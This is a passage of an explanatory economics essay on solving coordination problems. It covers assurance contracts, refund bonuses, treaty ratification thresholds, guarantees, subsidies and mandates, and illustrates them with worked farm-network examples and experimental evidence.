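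Networks that everyone wants but that are risky to join, such as the radio at a cost of 6, fall between these cases. The farms may be able to start one by talking, or by going first if the others can see it and follow quickly. If they don't trust one another's word and installation is slow, two binding promises could be enough to start the network. But a farm that values the radio at less than its cost would lose by keeping such a promise, so it has no reason to make one, however many of its neighbours already have.

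## Pledges that bind only if enough others sign

An assurance contract is a pledge that binds its signers only if enough others sign, and that returns their money if too few do. Kickstarter uses this rule for creative and commercial projects, collecting backers' money only if a project reaches its target. The ten farms could use it for either of their projects. To sign, a farm deposits 2 with somebody they all trust, who hands the deposits to the project only if at least six farms sign by the deadline.

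| Others who sign | Sign | Don't sign (radio) | Don't sign (levee) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| exactly 5 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 to 9 | 8 | 0 | 10 |

A farm that signs can no longer lose 2, so for the radio network, signing is never worse than abstaining and is better if at least five others sign. For the levee, the contract also removes the risk of a wasted contribution, but a farm still does better by abstaining if six others sign.

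Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, gives the example of a town that needs a dike. Everyone in the town refuses on principle to free-ride, but nobody knows this about the others. They will stay at home if they expect their neighbours to, but they can safely come to help build it if the mayor promises that work will begin only when enough people turn up.

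Even so, a refund helps the levee more than the table suggests. Suppose the farms can't settle who will sign, so each signs with the same probability. Signing and abstaining are then equally good when

8 × (chance that exactly five others sign) = 2 × (chance that six or more do)

This happens at a signing rate of about 69%. At any lower rate above zero, signing is better, because a farm's chance of being the sixth signer is then higher relative to its chance of being an unnecessary one. With a refund, contributions therefore climb to 69% from any starting point above zero, whereas without one they collapsed from any starting point below 43.5%. The refund also lets the farms build the levee 84% of the time instead of 80%. It matters more when the levee costs more. At a cost of 3 per farm, this kind of cooperation was impossible without a refund, but with one the farms build the levee about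 70% of the time.

However, nobody signing is still an equilibrium of both games, because one signature alone achieves nothing. Tabarrok points out that even a trivial inconvenience, such as the walk to the town hall, then gives people a reason to stay at home. If the walk lowers a farm's payoff by 0.1, the farm should sign up for the radio only if it sees at least a 1 in 80 chance that five others will. That is far lower than the one in five chance it needed without a refund, but a farm that expects nobody else to sign will still stay at home.

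### Paying people when a project fails

Tabarrok's solution is the dominant assurance contract, which pays signers a bonus if too few people sign. An entrepreneur sets the price, the required number of signatures and the bonus. If enough people sign, they pay the price and the entrepreneur supplies the good. Otherwise, signers pay nothing and each receives the bonus.

Suppose the bonus is 0.5. A farm that signs up for the radio gets 8 if the network goes ahead and 0.5 if it doesn't, while a farm that doesn't sign gets nothing either way. Signing is now a dominant strategy, so all ten farms sign and the entrepreneur never pays a bonus. Tabarrok shows that this works for any good from which the entrepreneur can exclude people who don't sign.

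For the levee, any bonus above zero rules out the equilibrium in which nobody signs, because a farm that expected the project to fail would sign to collect the money. In every remaining pure equilibrium, exactly six farms sign, but the bonus does not determine which six. If the farms sign independently with the same probability, a bonus of 0.5 raises their chance of success by less than one percentage point, and a bonus of 2 raises it only from 84% to 86%.

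The entrepreneur can remove the incentive to free-ride by requiring all ten signatures. Signing is then dominant at any price below 10, since a farm that refuses gets neither the levee nor the bonus. An entrepreneur with no rivals could therefore charge each farm almost 10 and collect nearly 100 for a levee that costs 12. Tabarrok expects competition between entrepreneurs to push the price down towards 1.2 per farm.

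This plan is risky if the entrepreneur doesn't know how much each farm values the levee. One farm that doesn't want it could make the project fail and leave the entrepreneur owing nine bonuses. Tabarrok also considers a large group in which each member's valuation is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The most profitable contract then requires about half of them to sign and succeeds only about half the time, even if the good costs nothing to produce.

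The entrepreneur's expected income is also small. In Tabarrok's model, it equals the lowest value at which somebody signs, times the number of signatures required, times the chance of getting *exactly* that number. This comes to about 2 for a group of 100 people who value the good at 50 in total, and about 20 for a group of 10,000 who value it at 5,000. The income grows much more slowly than the group because each signer is less likely to be pivotal in a larger group. *Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* concludes that such contracts can't raise much money in most realistic conditions, because it is hard to find many people who are sure to value a good above some minimum.

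### Bonuses that grow with the pledge

People often choose how much to give, as in the streetlight example. In *The provision point mechanism with refund bonuses*, Zubrickas (2014) adapts the idea to this case. A sponsor announces a pool of money, *B*. If the pledges fall short of the target, *T*, each person who pledged gets a refund plus a share of the pool in proportion to their pledge.

Nobody can now be content with a total well below the target. A pledge costs nothing if the project fails, and a larger pledge earns a larger share of the bonus, so people raise their pledges until the total approaches *T*. Whether it gets there depends on the size of the pool. Suppose the pledges exactly meet the target, and one contributor has pledged *x* towards a project worth *v* to them. They gain *v* − *x*. By pledging very slightly less, they could sink the project and collect almost *x*/*T* of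 the pool. They will leave their pledge alone only if

*v* − *x* ≥ (*x*/*T*) × *B*

which means that *x* can be at most *v* × *T*/(*T* + *B*). These maximum pledges add up to at least *T* only if

*B* ≤ total value − *T*

So the pool must not exceed the project's net value. Chandra, Gujar and Narahari (2016), in *Referral-Embedded Provision Point Mechanisms for Crowdfunding of Public Projects*, state that if the pool is within this limit, the pledges exactly meet the target in every pure equilibrium, and if it is larger, there is no pure equilibrium.

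In the streetlight example, where each neighbour values the light at 0.6 and it costs 1, the net value is 0.2.

| Bonus pool | Pledges that buy the light in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| 0 | any split of the cost between 0.4 and 0.6 each |
| 0.1 | any split between about 0.45 and 0.55 each |
| 0.2 | 0.5 each |
| 0.3 | none |

With a pool of 0.3, two neighbours who had pledged 0.5 would gain only 0.1 each from the light, but either could get nearly 0.15 by pledging slightly less and letting the project fail.

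A larger pool also divides the cost more equally, because nobody will accept a share that leaves them worse off than the bonus would. At the limit, the only equilibrium is for everyone to pay the same proportion of what the project is worth to them. Reaching that limit for the levee takes a pool of 88, more than seven times the construction cost. With a pool of 12, one farm could still pay as much as 5. In theory the sponsor never has to pay out the pool, but someone must have the money to cover it.

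An easier way to settle how contributions are divided is to require everyone's consent. Alberti and Cartwright argued that if the group gets the good only when everybody agrees, an equal split is the natural recommendation. Their experiment supported the prediction that requiring full agreement helps groups succeed. But it also gives every member a veto, which matters more in a large group or one whose members want different things.

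### Experiments with refund bonuses

Cason and Zubrickas (2017), in *Enhancing fundraising with refund bonuses*, tested the proportional bonus in the laboratory. Participants responded to it as the theory predicts but made systematic errors, so projects that should always have succeeded sometimes failed and the sponsor had to pay the bonus.

*Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding* (Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas, 2021) used a setting more like a real campaign. Groups of ten students had two minutes to raise 300 experimental dollars for a project worth between 20 and 100 to each of them. They could pledge as often as they liked and could see the running total. Every project's total value to the group was well above its cost. Some projects paid a 20% bonus if they failed, either on all pledges or only on those made in the first minute.

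| | No bonus | Bonus at any time | Early bonus only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects funded | 43.5% | 60.5% | 67.0% |
| Average shortfall of failed projects | 86 | 29 | 50 |
| Projects that one person could at some point have profitably completed | 65% | 94% | 89% |
| Median time when this first happened (seconds) | 88 | 110 | 58 |
| Average bonuses paid per project | none | 21 | 13 |

Without a bonus, projects that started slowly seldom recovered, and 22% of people gave nothing to the projects that failed, compared with about 8% with either bonus. The smaller shortfalls suggest that bonuses removed the outcome in which hardly anybody gives, as the theory predicts.

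The difference in success between the two bonuses could be due to chance, but people clearly pledged at different times under them. When a late pledge earned the same bonus as an early one, people waited until the last few seconds, and some projects then failed because nobody had time to fill the gap. Damle and Gujar (2024), in *Analyzing Crowdfunding of Public Projects Under Dynamic Beliefs*, describe the same danger as a "race" to contribute at the deadline. Early bonuses avoid most of this rush, and the students kept giving after the first minute even though later pledges earned nothing extra.

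Early bonuses could also fund many more projects while leaving the fundraiser about as well off as with no bonus. Suppose the project costs 273, so the fundraiser keeps at least 27 whenever a group reaches 300. After paying any bonuses, the fundraiser would earn an average of 15.4 per project with no bonus, 3.1 with a bonus at any time and 16.4 with an early bonus. A smaller early bonus of 10% was less effective, with 49% of projects funded.

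Bonuses seem to help even when each person would rather leave the job to others. Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* (2026) summarizes an experiment on the holdout problem. A buyer needs several owners to sell, but those who refuse can earn more, so each owner has a reason to wait for the others, as with the levee. In the second half of the sessions, owners who could get a refund bonus agreed to sell 35% more often, and their groups reached the threshold nearly twice as often.

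### When people doubt the project

In these experiments, reaching the target always benefited the group. Real backers often don't know whether a project is any good. They get a refund only if the project misses its target, so they aren't protected if it is funded and turns out to be worthless.

A bonus can signal something about a project's quality, since a promise to pay for failure costs less for an entrepreneur who expects to succeed. Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2024), in *Signaling Quality*, studied projects that needed two investors. A good project earned each investor $3 and a bad one lost them their dollar, while a safe alternative earned $1.50. Only the entrepreneur knew for certain whether a project was good, although investors sometimes received a warning about a bad one. In some sessions the entrepreneur chose whether to offer each investor a $1 bonus, and in others a random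 draw decided.

Entrepreneurs who could choose whether to offer the bonus did so for 70% of good projects and 31% of bad ones. Investors who had received no warning backed 79% of the projects with a bonus and 23% of those without. As a result, 46% of good projects were funded, compared with 17.5% when bonuses were assigned at random. About 13% of bad projects were funded under either arrangement. Random bonuses gave investors the same protection but were unrelated to project quality, so most of the improvement must have come from the entrepreneurs' choices.

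Refundable pledges can also encourage people to back projects they doubt. Amir, Hoter and Koren (2025), in *Strategic Behavior in Crowdfunding*, ran an online experiment with 1,368 participants, including those in a pilot. Each saw one piece of evidence about whether an investment would pay off, then decided whether to invest. The experiment offered no bonus, and participants' money was at stake only if at least half of their group, or in some groups at least 80%, also invested.

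In small groups, about 87% of people with weak, unfavourable evidence invested anyway, apparently trusting that the investment would go ahead only if others had seen better evidence. But when nearly everyone reasons like this, reaching the threshold reveals little about what evidence people saw. Even when each person's evidence was 85% accurate, groups made the right decision only half the time, whereas groups that voted on the same kind of evidence were right at least 95% of the time.

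Raising the threshold from 50% to 80% increased the estimated share of people who stayed out despite favourable evidence from 3.4% to 10.2%. The higher threshold should have made investing safer, because it takes more support to put anyone's money at risk. Amir and colleagues suspect that the stricter rule confused people or made them overestimate the danger. An organiser who sets a high threshold to reassure people may therefore put some of them off.

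Other projects fail because too few people hear about them. Chandra and colleagues report that only 44% of the projects on Spacehive, a British site for community projects, got funded. They propose another bonus for contributors who bring in others, also paid only if the project fails. There is little evidence from real campaigns for either this bonus or the refund bonus, and the economists who developed refund bonuses ran all the bonus experiments described here.

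### Refunds and seed money in a real appeal

List and Lucking-Reiley (2002), in *The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving*, tested ordinary refunds in the field. They wrote to 3,000 households in Florida to raise money for a university research centre. They divided the households at random into six groups of 500 and asked each group to help buy a different $3,000 computer. They told every household how much of the price the centre had already raised, and promised half of the households a refund if their group fell short.

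| Already raised | Still needed | Given without a refund offer | Given with a refund offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 | $2,700 | $202 | $379 |
| $1,000 | $2,000 | $805 | $863 |
| $2,000 | $1,000 | $1,485 | $1,775 |

The refund offer raised total gifts by 21%. The increase came from larger gifts, since almost the same number of households gave with the offer (91) as without it (92). Seed money had a much larger effect. Raising it from 10% to 67% of the price increased gifts from $581 to $3,260, because more people gave and the donations were larger.

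The refund probably mattered less here than it would for the levee. The centre promised donors without a refund offer that it would spend their gifts on other expenses if it couldn't buy the computer, so the money wouldn't be entirely wasted. The refund also cost the centre money. Two of the three groups with a refund offer fell short, and the centre had to return their gifts. It kept $1,775 from the households with a refund offer and $2,492 from those without one, even though the households with the offer had given more.

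The large effect of seed money fits the theory that people give more readily when the target is within reach. But the seed money could also have reassured people that other donors had examined the centre and approved of it, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

### Treaties that wait for enough members

Governments use assurance contracts too. Most multilateral treaties take effect only after a minimum number of countries have ratified them, so no country has to take on the obligations alone. Whether a minimum is enough depends on whether the treaty resembles the radio example or the levee example.

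Scott Barrett's *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) uses oil tankers to illustrate the difference. Early rules limited how much oily water tankers could discharge at sea, but violations were hard to detect. The 1973 MARPOL convention and its 1978 protocol required large new tankers to carry ballast water in tanks that never held oil. Port inspectors can easily check for these tanks, and countries can turn away ships that lack them. As more ports insist on the standard, a tanker that doesn't meet it has fewer places to go, so shipowners and their governments have more reason to adopt it. MARPOL needed ratification by at least 15 countries that together had at least half of the world's merchant tonnage, and it came into force in 1983. It now covers nearly all the world's shipping.

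A treaty that only limits greenhouse gas emissions doesn't have this advantage, because countries outside it still benefit from the members' cuts. A minimum number of members protects the first countries to ratify, but it doesn't stop others from free-riding once the treaty is in force. Negotiators could require every country to join, but the threat to abandon the treaty after one refusal would be hard to believe, because the remaining countries would usually do better to go ahead without the one that refused, just as the nine farms would still want a levee.

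The legal threshold may also have little to do with the number of members needed for the benefit. The High Seas Treaty, which allows countries to create protected areas in international waters, needed 60 ratifications to come into force. It reached that number in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. Every country's ratification counted equally, regardless of the size of its fishing fleet. The 60th ratification activated the treaty's institutions but did not ensure that the countries whose ships matter most would obey its decisions.

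American states have tried a similar approach to presidential elections. Under the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, member states agree to give their electoral votes to the candidate who wins the most votes nationwide. The agreement takes effect only when its members have at least 270 of the 538 electoral votes, enough to decide the election. Without this condition, a state could give its electoral votes to a candidate its own voters had rejected and still not change who became president.

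When Maine joined in April 2024, the members were 17 states and the District of Columbia, all of which usually vote for Democratic presidential candidates. Together they had 209 electoral votes, 61 short of the target. The condition has made it safe for supporters to join early. But leaders in many of the remaining states oppose the change or think it would hurt their party, and a guarantee that enough others will join gives them no reason to sign.

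### From signatures to action

Many pledges are much weaker than the law a state passes to join the compact or the payment a Kickstarter backer authorises. In 2001 the Free State Project began asking libertarians to promise to move to the same American state within five years of 20,000 people signing. It later chose New Hampshire. The project reached its target in February 2016, but by 2022 it counted only about 6,000 people who had moved, at most about 30% of the signers.

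The low figure is understandable. Some people had signed more than ten years earlier, moving meant finding a job and leaving friends behind, and nobody could make them go. Having 6,000 people may still help a movement that hoped to influence a small state, but it would be no use to a project that could not work without 20,000.

If signers can back out, a pledge should require more signatures than the project needs participants. Suppose each farm that signs up for the radio has an 80% chance of buying a set. Six signatures produce a working network only 26% of the time, eight about 80% of the time, and ten about 97% of the time. A contract that takes effect at six signatures therefore leaves farmers with the fear of waste it was supposed to remove. Deposits avoid this problem when people pledge money, but future labour or a change of address is harder to hold in escrow.

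A May 2026 proposal for a conditional work stoppage by AI researchers would face the same difficulty. Researchers at seven leading AI developers, two of them Chinese, would promise to stop advancing AI capabilities for a set number of months if enough of their peers promised too. A website would show how many had signed at each company without naming the companies. Signing would be easy, but anyone who then stopped work could lose their job, and some foreign researchers in the United States would have only 60 days to find a new employer to sponsor their visa. Companies could instead make the agreement themselves, and Anthropic has said it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. But Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that American courts might treat a formal pact as an illegal agreement between competitors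 to restrict output, without considering its safety benefits. Commitments, inspections and penalties would make the pact more reliable but would also help to prove that an agreement existed. Felstead's cleanest solution is for Congress to require developers to stop when their systems cross specified capability thresholds, because companies that obey a law aren't conspiring with one another.

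## Subsidies, guarantees, seeding and mandates

An outside authority, such as a government, can help a network in ways its members can't, by insuring people against joining too early, paying them to join or ordering them to. Suppose a county council wants the ten farms to set up the radio network, which needs six members and is worth 10 to each. If joining costs 2, the farms may well set it up without help. If joining costs 6, they will stay out, according to the global games argument, even though each would gain 4 from a full network.

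### Insuring the first to join

A guarantee is the cheapest measure if it works. The council promises to pay every farm that joins 2.1 if fewer than six join. A farm that joins ends up with 0.1 if the network fails and 8 if it succeeds, so joining is better than staying out whatever the others do. All ten farms join, and the council pays nothing. If joining costs 6, a promise of 6.1 has the same effect. The promise resembles the failure bonus in a dominant assurance contract, except that the farms buy their radios before they learn whether enough others have joined.

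Dybvig and Spatt designed insurance of this kind for people who value a network differently. As Park explains, it protects adopters in case fewer people adopt than in the best equilibrium, which leaves the best equilibrium as the only one. Rohlfs's telephone network shows how this could work. At a price of 0.16, the best equilibrium has 80% of people subscribing, and the last of them would pay 0.2 if everybody subscribed. Suppose the government promises each subscriber

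0.2 × (0.8 − *f*)

where *f* is the share of people who subscribe. If only half do, each subscriber receives 0.06. Somebody who would pay 0.3 for a full network gets 0.15 from the telephone and 0.06 from the government, which together exceed the price. Somebody who would pay only 0.1 gets a total of 0.11 and stays out. At any share above zero, exactly the right 80% of people want to subscribe, and once they do, the government owes them nothing. (If nobody subscribed, the payment would only just cover the price, so the government would have to promise slightly more in that case.)

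*The Global Climate Game* (Heijmans, 2022) extends the idea to renewable energy, which is partly a network good and partly a public good. Each switch to renewables makes the environment cleaner for everyone and makes renewables cheaper for others who switch. Suppose ten countries are each deciding whether to switch. Renewables cost a country 10 more than fossil fuels if it switches alone, 9 more if two countries switch, and so on down to 1 more if all ten do. Each switch brings environmental benefits worth 3 to every country, including the one that switches. A country that switches alone loses 7, but once the other nine have switched, the tenth gains 2 by switching too.

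Heijmans's "network subsidy" pays adopters the extra cost they bear because others haven't switched. A lone adopter would receive 9, and five adopters would receive 5 each. With the subsidy, a country gains 2 by switching, no matter how many others switch, so all ten switch and the subsidy falls to zero.

Insurance doesn't remove free riding, however. If each switch were worth only 0.5 to every country, each would still be 4 better off if they all switched, but any one of them could save 0.5 by keeping fossil fuels. Heijmans would add a tax on fossil fuels, which would have to exceed 0.5 in this example. No country would pay it, because they would all switch. But there is no world government to insure or tax countries, so the scheme suits firms and households within one country better.

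Any guarantee also depends on people believing it. If the farms think the council has only an even chance of paying, a farm that expects the network to fail will join only if the council promises more than 4. The council could remove the doubt by depositing the money in advance. The most it could owe is 10.5 if it promises 2.1 per farm and 30.5 if it promises 6.1, in both cases when exactly five farms join.

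A guarantee can also cost nothing when the council backs the worse network. Suppose the farms could choose between a radio worth 10 to each member and an incompatible one worth 6, both costing 2. If the council guarantees the one worth 6, all the farms may join it and gain 4 each instead of 8, and the council would receive no bill that might alert it to the mistake.

### When nobody knows how many people want it

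In Dybvig and Spatt's model, the government has to know how many people would adopt in the best equilibrium to tell whether too few have adopted. Park studied an organiser who knows only how likely each valuation is. By chance, some groups will contain few people who want the product, so an organiser who insures adopters will sometimes have to pay out.

Park's solution is to charge every adopter a fixed fee and give a fixed prize to one adopter chosen at random. Each adopter is more likely to win when fewer people adopt, so the prize works like a subsidy that is largest when the network is smallest.

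Suppose two farms could set up a radio link. Each radio costs 1.6, and the link's value to each farm is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. In the best equilibrium, a farm buys a radio if it values the link at more than 2, because there is an 80% chance that its neighbour will buy one too. But there is also an equilibrium in which neither farm ever buys.

Now an organiser charges each buyer 3 and offers a prize of 5. A farm that expects its neighbour to stay out is certain to win if it buys, so it gains 0.4 by buying even if it can't talk to anyone. That rules out the equilibrium in which neither buys. In the best equilibrium, a buyer has a 60% chance of winning, so the expected prize equals the fee of 3 and the scheme doesn't change which farms want to buy.

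| Farms that buy | Chance | Fees collected | Prize | Organiser's balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64% | 6 | 5 | +1 |
| 1 | 32% | 3 | 5 | −2 |
| 0 | 4% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The organiser breaks even on average but needs enough money to cover a bad result. Park proves that an organiser can always reach the best unaided equilibrium at no cost on average. The larger network that would be best for society requires a net subsidy, and a profit-maximising organiser will choose a smaller network than the best unaided one. The proof assumes that people care only about their average winnings. Cautious people would dislike paying 3 for a lottery ticket, but the organiser could instead split the prize evenly among the buyers.

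### Paying only some of the farms

If the farms don't trust promises about the future, the council can pay some of them to join now. The economists Ilya Segal and Eyal Winter have analysed this strategy, called divide and conquer, in which an organiser pays some people enough that they will join whatever others do, and relies on the rest to follow. When joining costs 2, the council pays five farms slightly more than 2 each, and the other five then join without payment.

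The payments can be smaller if the benefit builds up gradually. In the version of the network where each other member is worth 0.6 to a farm, the first farm needs the full 2, because it might be the only member. The second can rely on the first to join, so it needs only 1.4. The third needs 0.8, the fourth 0.2 and the rest nothing. The council can start the network for slightly more than 4.4 in total, and the farms end up 34 better off between them, before counting the payments.

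Paying only some farms treats identical farms differently. In the original network, a paid farm ends up with about 10 and an unpaid one with 8. If joining costs 6, the figures are 10 and 4. Farms that learn of the plan may refuse to join, hoping the council will pay them too.

*Unraveling Coordination Problems* (2023) avoids this unfairness by combining subsidies with the global games argument. Identical players receive equal subsidies, each too small to make joining the best choice regardless of what others do. The rule predicts that all ten farms will join once the cost falls below 5, so if joining costs 6, the council can pay each farm slightly more than 1. It could instead pay two farms in full, since the other eight would then join at any cost up to about 6.3.

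| Measure | Total paid if joining costs 2 | Total paid if joining costs 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee against failure | 0 | 0 |
| Equal payments that tip the balance | 0 | just over 10 |
| Full payment to two farms | not needed | just over 12 |
| Full payment to five farms | just over 10 | just over 30 |
| Full payment to all ten farms | just over 20 | just over 60 |

The second and third rows assume that farms consider every number of other joiners equally likely. Experimental support for this assumption is mixed, so a council that relied on it might pay 10 and still get no network. When joining costs 6, paying five farms costs three times as much, but the other farms then need to know only that those five have joined.

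### Whom to pay

In *Who Matters in Coordination Problems?*, Sákovics and Steiner (2012) recommend subsidising people who help others a lot by joining but gain little when others join. For example, a hilltop farm whose radio relays everyone's signals would be a good choice if its owner seldom needed to call anyone.

The second half of the advice may seem odd, because organisers often think first of recruiting enthusiasts. Suppose joining costs 6, and a working network is worth 20 to five of the farms and 8 to the other five. To join, the first group needs to be 30% sure of success and the second 75% sure. Under the rule for this network when benefits differ, the farms join only if these required confidence levels average less than 50%. They average 52.5%, so the farms stay out.

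Paying 2 to one of the less interested farms would lower the confidence it needs from 75% to 50%, which brings the average down to 50%. The same payment to an enthusiast would lower the confidence it needs only from 30% to 20%, so the council would have to pay the enthusiast 5 to bring the average down to 50%. In an earlier version of their article, Sákovics and Steiner (2010) conclude that people who gain little from a project's success have a large effect on whether the group coordinates.

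An organiser may also try to recruit well-connected adopters first. Kikuchi (2026), in *Technology Adoption and Network Externalities in Financial Systems*, studied how 17 of the world's most important banks adopted SWIFT gpi, a faster service for payments between banks. The better-connected banks tended to adopt earlier. The founding members made up 29% of the banks but accounted for 39% of the group's total influence in Kikuchi's model. This fits the strategy, but well-connected banks probably had the most to gain and might have adopted first anyway. Under Sákovics and Steiner's advice, subsidies would go to well-connected banks with little to gain.

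Some networks connect two groups, and an authority can start with either. Kikuchi cites work by Higgins (2024) on a Mexican programme that gave debit cards to poor households. Shops responded by installing card terminals, which raised card adoption among other consumers by 21%.

### Starting a network or supporting it for good

Some networks need money only to get started, while others would collapse whenever the money stopped. Dong and Wu distinguish these cases using a "matching transfer", which pays each user of a government bond in proportion to the benefit they get from the existing network. A 50% match, for example, raises that benefit by half.

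The bond with a quality of 2.5 has a critical mass of 20% and an established network of 80%. If only 10% of institutions use it, the network shrinks to nothing without a match, but grows with a match of more than a third. With a 50% match, and institutions that reconsider their choice once a year on average, the share of users rises from 10% to 20% in about 17 months. Once it passes 20%, the government can stop paying and the network grows to 80% by itself. If the government stopped at 19%, the network would collapse and the spending would be wasted. Since no government knows the critical mass exactly, paying for slightly too long is safer than stopping slightly too soon.

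Even an established network is too small, a separate problem that a permanent match would solve. A 100% match would pay institutions for the whole benefit they bring to others, and the network would grow from 80% to about 96%. That is the best size if the government can raise the money without harming the economy. The network would shrink back if the match ended.

A bond with a quality of 1.5 can't sustain any network unaided. A 100% match would support a network of about 87%, whose benefits would exceed its costs, but only while the payments continued. If an authority assumed the bond needed help only at launch and then ended the match, the network would disappear.

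The match also can't start a network that has no users, because it pays a proportion of the benefit from existing users. It pays more as the network grows, whereas a guarantee pays only if the network stays small.

Ercole proposes a subsidy for the first doctors to reorganise their work around a new AI system. It pays them what they give up by adopting fully instead of partly, minus their share of the systemic benefit:

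*s*\* = (*c*0 − *c*P) + (*b*P − *b*G) − αΦ(*e*)

In the earlier example, where doctors receive half of the systemic benefit, the subsidy starts at nearly 7 and shrinks as adoption grows. It only makes up the difference, so early adopters end up no better off than colleagues who adopt partly. This makes it less unfair than the payments to five of the farms.

Ercole writes that the subsidy falls to zero as adoption approaches the threshold *e*\*, but by the formula a doctor still needs a subsidy of 2 at that threshold. The subsidy reaches zero only at the tipping point in Ercole's model. In the example, the threshold corresponds to 50% of doctors adopting fully, and the tipping point to 55%. If a hospital stopped paying at 50%, doctors would abandon full adoption.

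The cost ratchet could close this gap. If the cost of full adoption falls 10% a month, a hospital can safely stop paying after holding adoption just above 50% for about four months.

Ercole also suggests recruiting whole teams instead of scattered individuals. If a hospital can afford to pay a fifth of its doctors, it can convert everyone in two of its ten teams or a fifth of every team. The first plan works better if each team runs its own appointments, because those two teams will then have passed the tipping point. If the whole hospital shares one booking system, grouping the doctors helps much less.

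### Payment apps in India and Costa Rica

A sudden shortage of cash in India worked like a large, temporary subsidy for electronic payments. On 8 November 2016, the government voided the two highest-value banknotes without warning. They made up 86.4% of the cash in circulation, and the cash supply did not return to normal until early 2017. In *Shocks and Technology Adoption*, Crouzet, Gupta and Mezzanotti (2023) studied how shops responded, using data from the country's leading digital wallet. The wallet charged no usage fees, and a shop needed only a mobile phone and a bank account to use it.

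Many shops joined during the shortage and stayed afterwards, but they may have stayed only because they had already set up the wallet. The stronger evidence that shops influenced one another comes from the districts where cash was scarcest, where new shops went on joining at a higher rate after cash had returned. Crouzet and colleagues estimate that adoption would have been about 45% lower if shops hadn't benefited from others' use of the wallet.

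The shortage had much weaker lasting effects in districts far from the cities where many shops already used the wallet. A short push can lift adoption past critical mass in places that are already close to it, but where adoption starts far below that level, it fades once the push ends. Brief programmes can therefore widen the gap between regions. In Crouzet and colleagues' model, a shortage half as severe at first but twice as persistent would have raised long-run adoption by about 20% and left smaller regional differences.

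Yadav and Das (2024), in *Digital payments in India*, found insufficient evidence that the policy increased digital payments. They measured the value of transactions as a percentage of the money supply, while Crouzet and colleagues counted the shops using a single digital wallet. Both findings could be right if many small shops joined but handled too little money to affect the national total. Few governments would copy the policy anyway. Crouzet and colleagues warn that it did significant economic harm, and they found that consumption fell temporarily.

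The Central Bank of Costa Rica launched a payment app, SINPE Móvil, in 2015, and more than 60% of adults were using it by 2021. In *Strategic Complementarities in a Dynamic Model of Technology Adoption*, Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2023) tested whether people used it because others did. They followed workers who lost their jobs in mass layoffs and found new ones. If the share of colleagues with the app was 10 percentage points higher at the new firm, a worker who didn't have it was about 3.5 percentage points more likely to adopt it within six months. People who already had the app also used it more when more of their colleagues did, which suggests that the effect wasn't only due to workers hearing about the app from new colleagues.

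Alvarez and colleagues then calculated the best subsidy. Everyone who uses the app at a given time receives the same amount, which grows because each new user benefits a larger network. The subsidy eventually reaches about half of what the average user gains from the app, and everyone who knows about the app adopts it. People gain nothing by waiting for the subsidy to rise, because those who join early also receive the later payments. Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion about universal adoption in a newer version of the paper.

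Costa Rica never tried the subsidy, so these estimates come from a model fitted to the country's data. The subsidy would mainly have made adoption faster. The model predicts that 93% of people in the typical neighbourhood will eventually adopt the app even without a subsidy, but with one, adoption in early 2021 would have been more than 30 percentage points higher than it was. The subsidy would have made almost no difference during the first three years, because hardly anyone knew the app existed. In a 2017 survey, only about 5% of adults had heard of it, so advertising should have come first.

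El Salvador's government gave a $30 bonus in bitcoin to citizens who downloaded its payment app, Chivo Wallet, whether or not they went on to use it. About 70% of the population knew about the app within seven months, but few people adopted it. Alvarez and colleagues suggest that the bonus was too small to rule out the equilibrium in which nobody adopts.

Subsidies may matter less than making a payment app cheap and easy to join. In *Drivers of Digital Payment Adoption*, Argente, Gonzalez Alvarez and colleagues compare Costa Rica's SINPE Móvil, Brazil's Pix and Mexico's CoDi. SINPE Móvil and Pix reached nearly every income group within five years, while CoDi still has few users, most of them well off. Argente and colleagues attribute the success of the first two to low adoption costs, strong network effects, early publicity and coordination among the institutions that offered the service.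 Three countries are too few to show which of these factors mattered most.

### Ordering everyone to change

At 4:50 a.m. on Sunday 3 September 1967, the drivers still on Sweden's roads stopped, crossed from the left side to the right, and waited until 5:00 before driving on. The government had banned most private traffic that night so that workers could finish changing the road signs and junctions.

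A subsidy could not have started this change with a few early adopters, because a driver who switched sides alone would have crashed. Everyone had to switch at the same time, and only the state could set that time and rebuild the roads before it. Afterwards the new rule needed little enforcement, because anyone who broke it would have been driving towards oncoming traffic.

The council could order the farms to join the radio network in the same way. If joining costs 2, a fine of slightly more than 2 makes joining the better choice even for a farm that expects the network to fail. No farm would have to pay the fine, and the council could repeal the order once the network was running. The order wouldn't have to cover every farm, because once five join, the rest will follow. A council that owned five farms could enrol those instead. An order to pay for the levee would have to stay in force,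 because farms would want to stop paying as soon as they could.

A mandate can do more harm than a subsidy when the authority is wrong about what people want. A farm that values the radio at 1 can turn down a payment, but an order leaves it 1 worse off. In a 1955 referendum, about 83% of Swedish voters rejected driving on the right, but parliament approved the change eight years later. The case for the change was still strong, because Norway and Finland already drove on the right and most Swedish cars had their steering wheels on the left. But voters knew that they would bear the cost and danger of the change, so they had reasons to oppose it besides a lack of confidence in one another.

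Laws can also move a group off a network all at once, as Australia's age limit for social media is meant to do.

### Making it useful before others join

Designers can sometimes do without an outside authority by making a product useful to its first users. If the farms' radios also received weather forecasts worth 2.1 to each farm, each would pay 2 for a radio even if no neighbour did. If joining cost 6, forecasts worth slightly more than 1 could encourage farms to join in the same way as the council's equal payments.

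Internet engineers call a technology "incrementally deployable" if it benefits early adopters even while everyone else still uses the old one. Avramopoulos (2016), in *Jump-starting coordination in a stag hunt*, argues that several improvements to the internet stalled because they lacked this property. One was a secure version of the system that networks use to share routes for sending data. A network that adopted it alone would bear the cost without becoming any safer.

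Avramopoulos thinks regulation is a poor remedy here. Engineers would have to persuade lawmakers in many countries, the lawmakers would face a coordination problem of their own, and everyone would have to start again for the next improvement. Avramopoulos instead proposes either insurance for early adopters or a vote backed by enforceable commitments.

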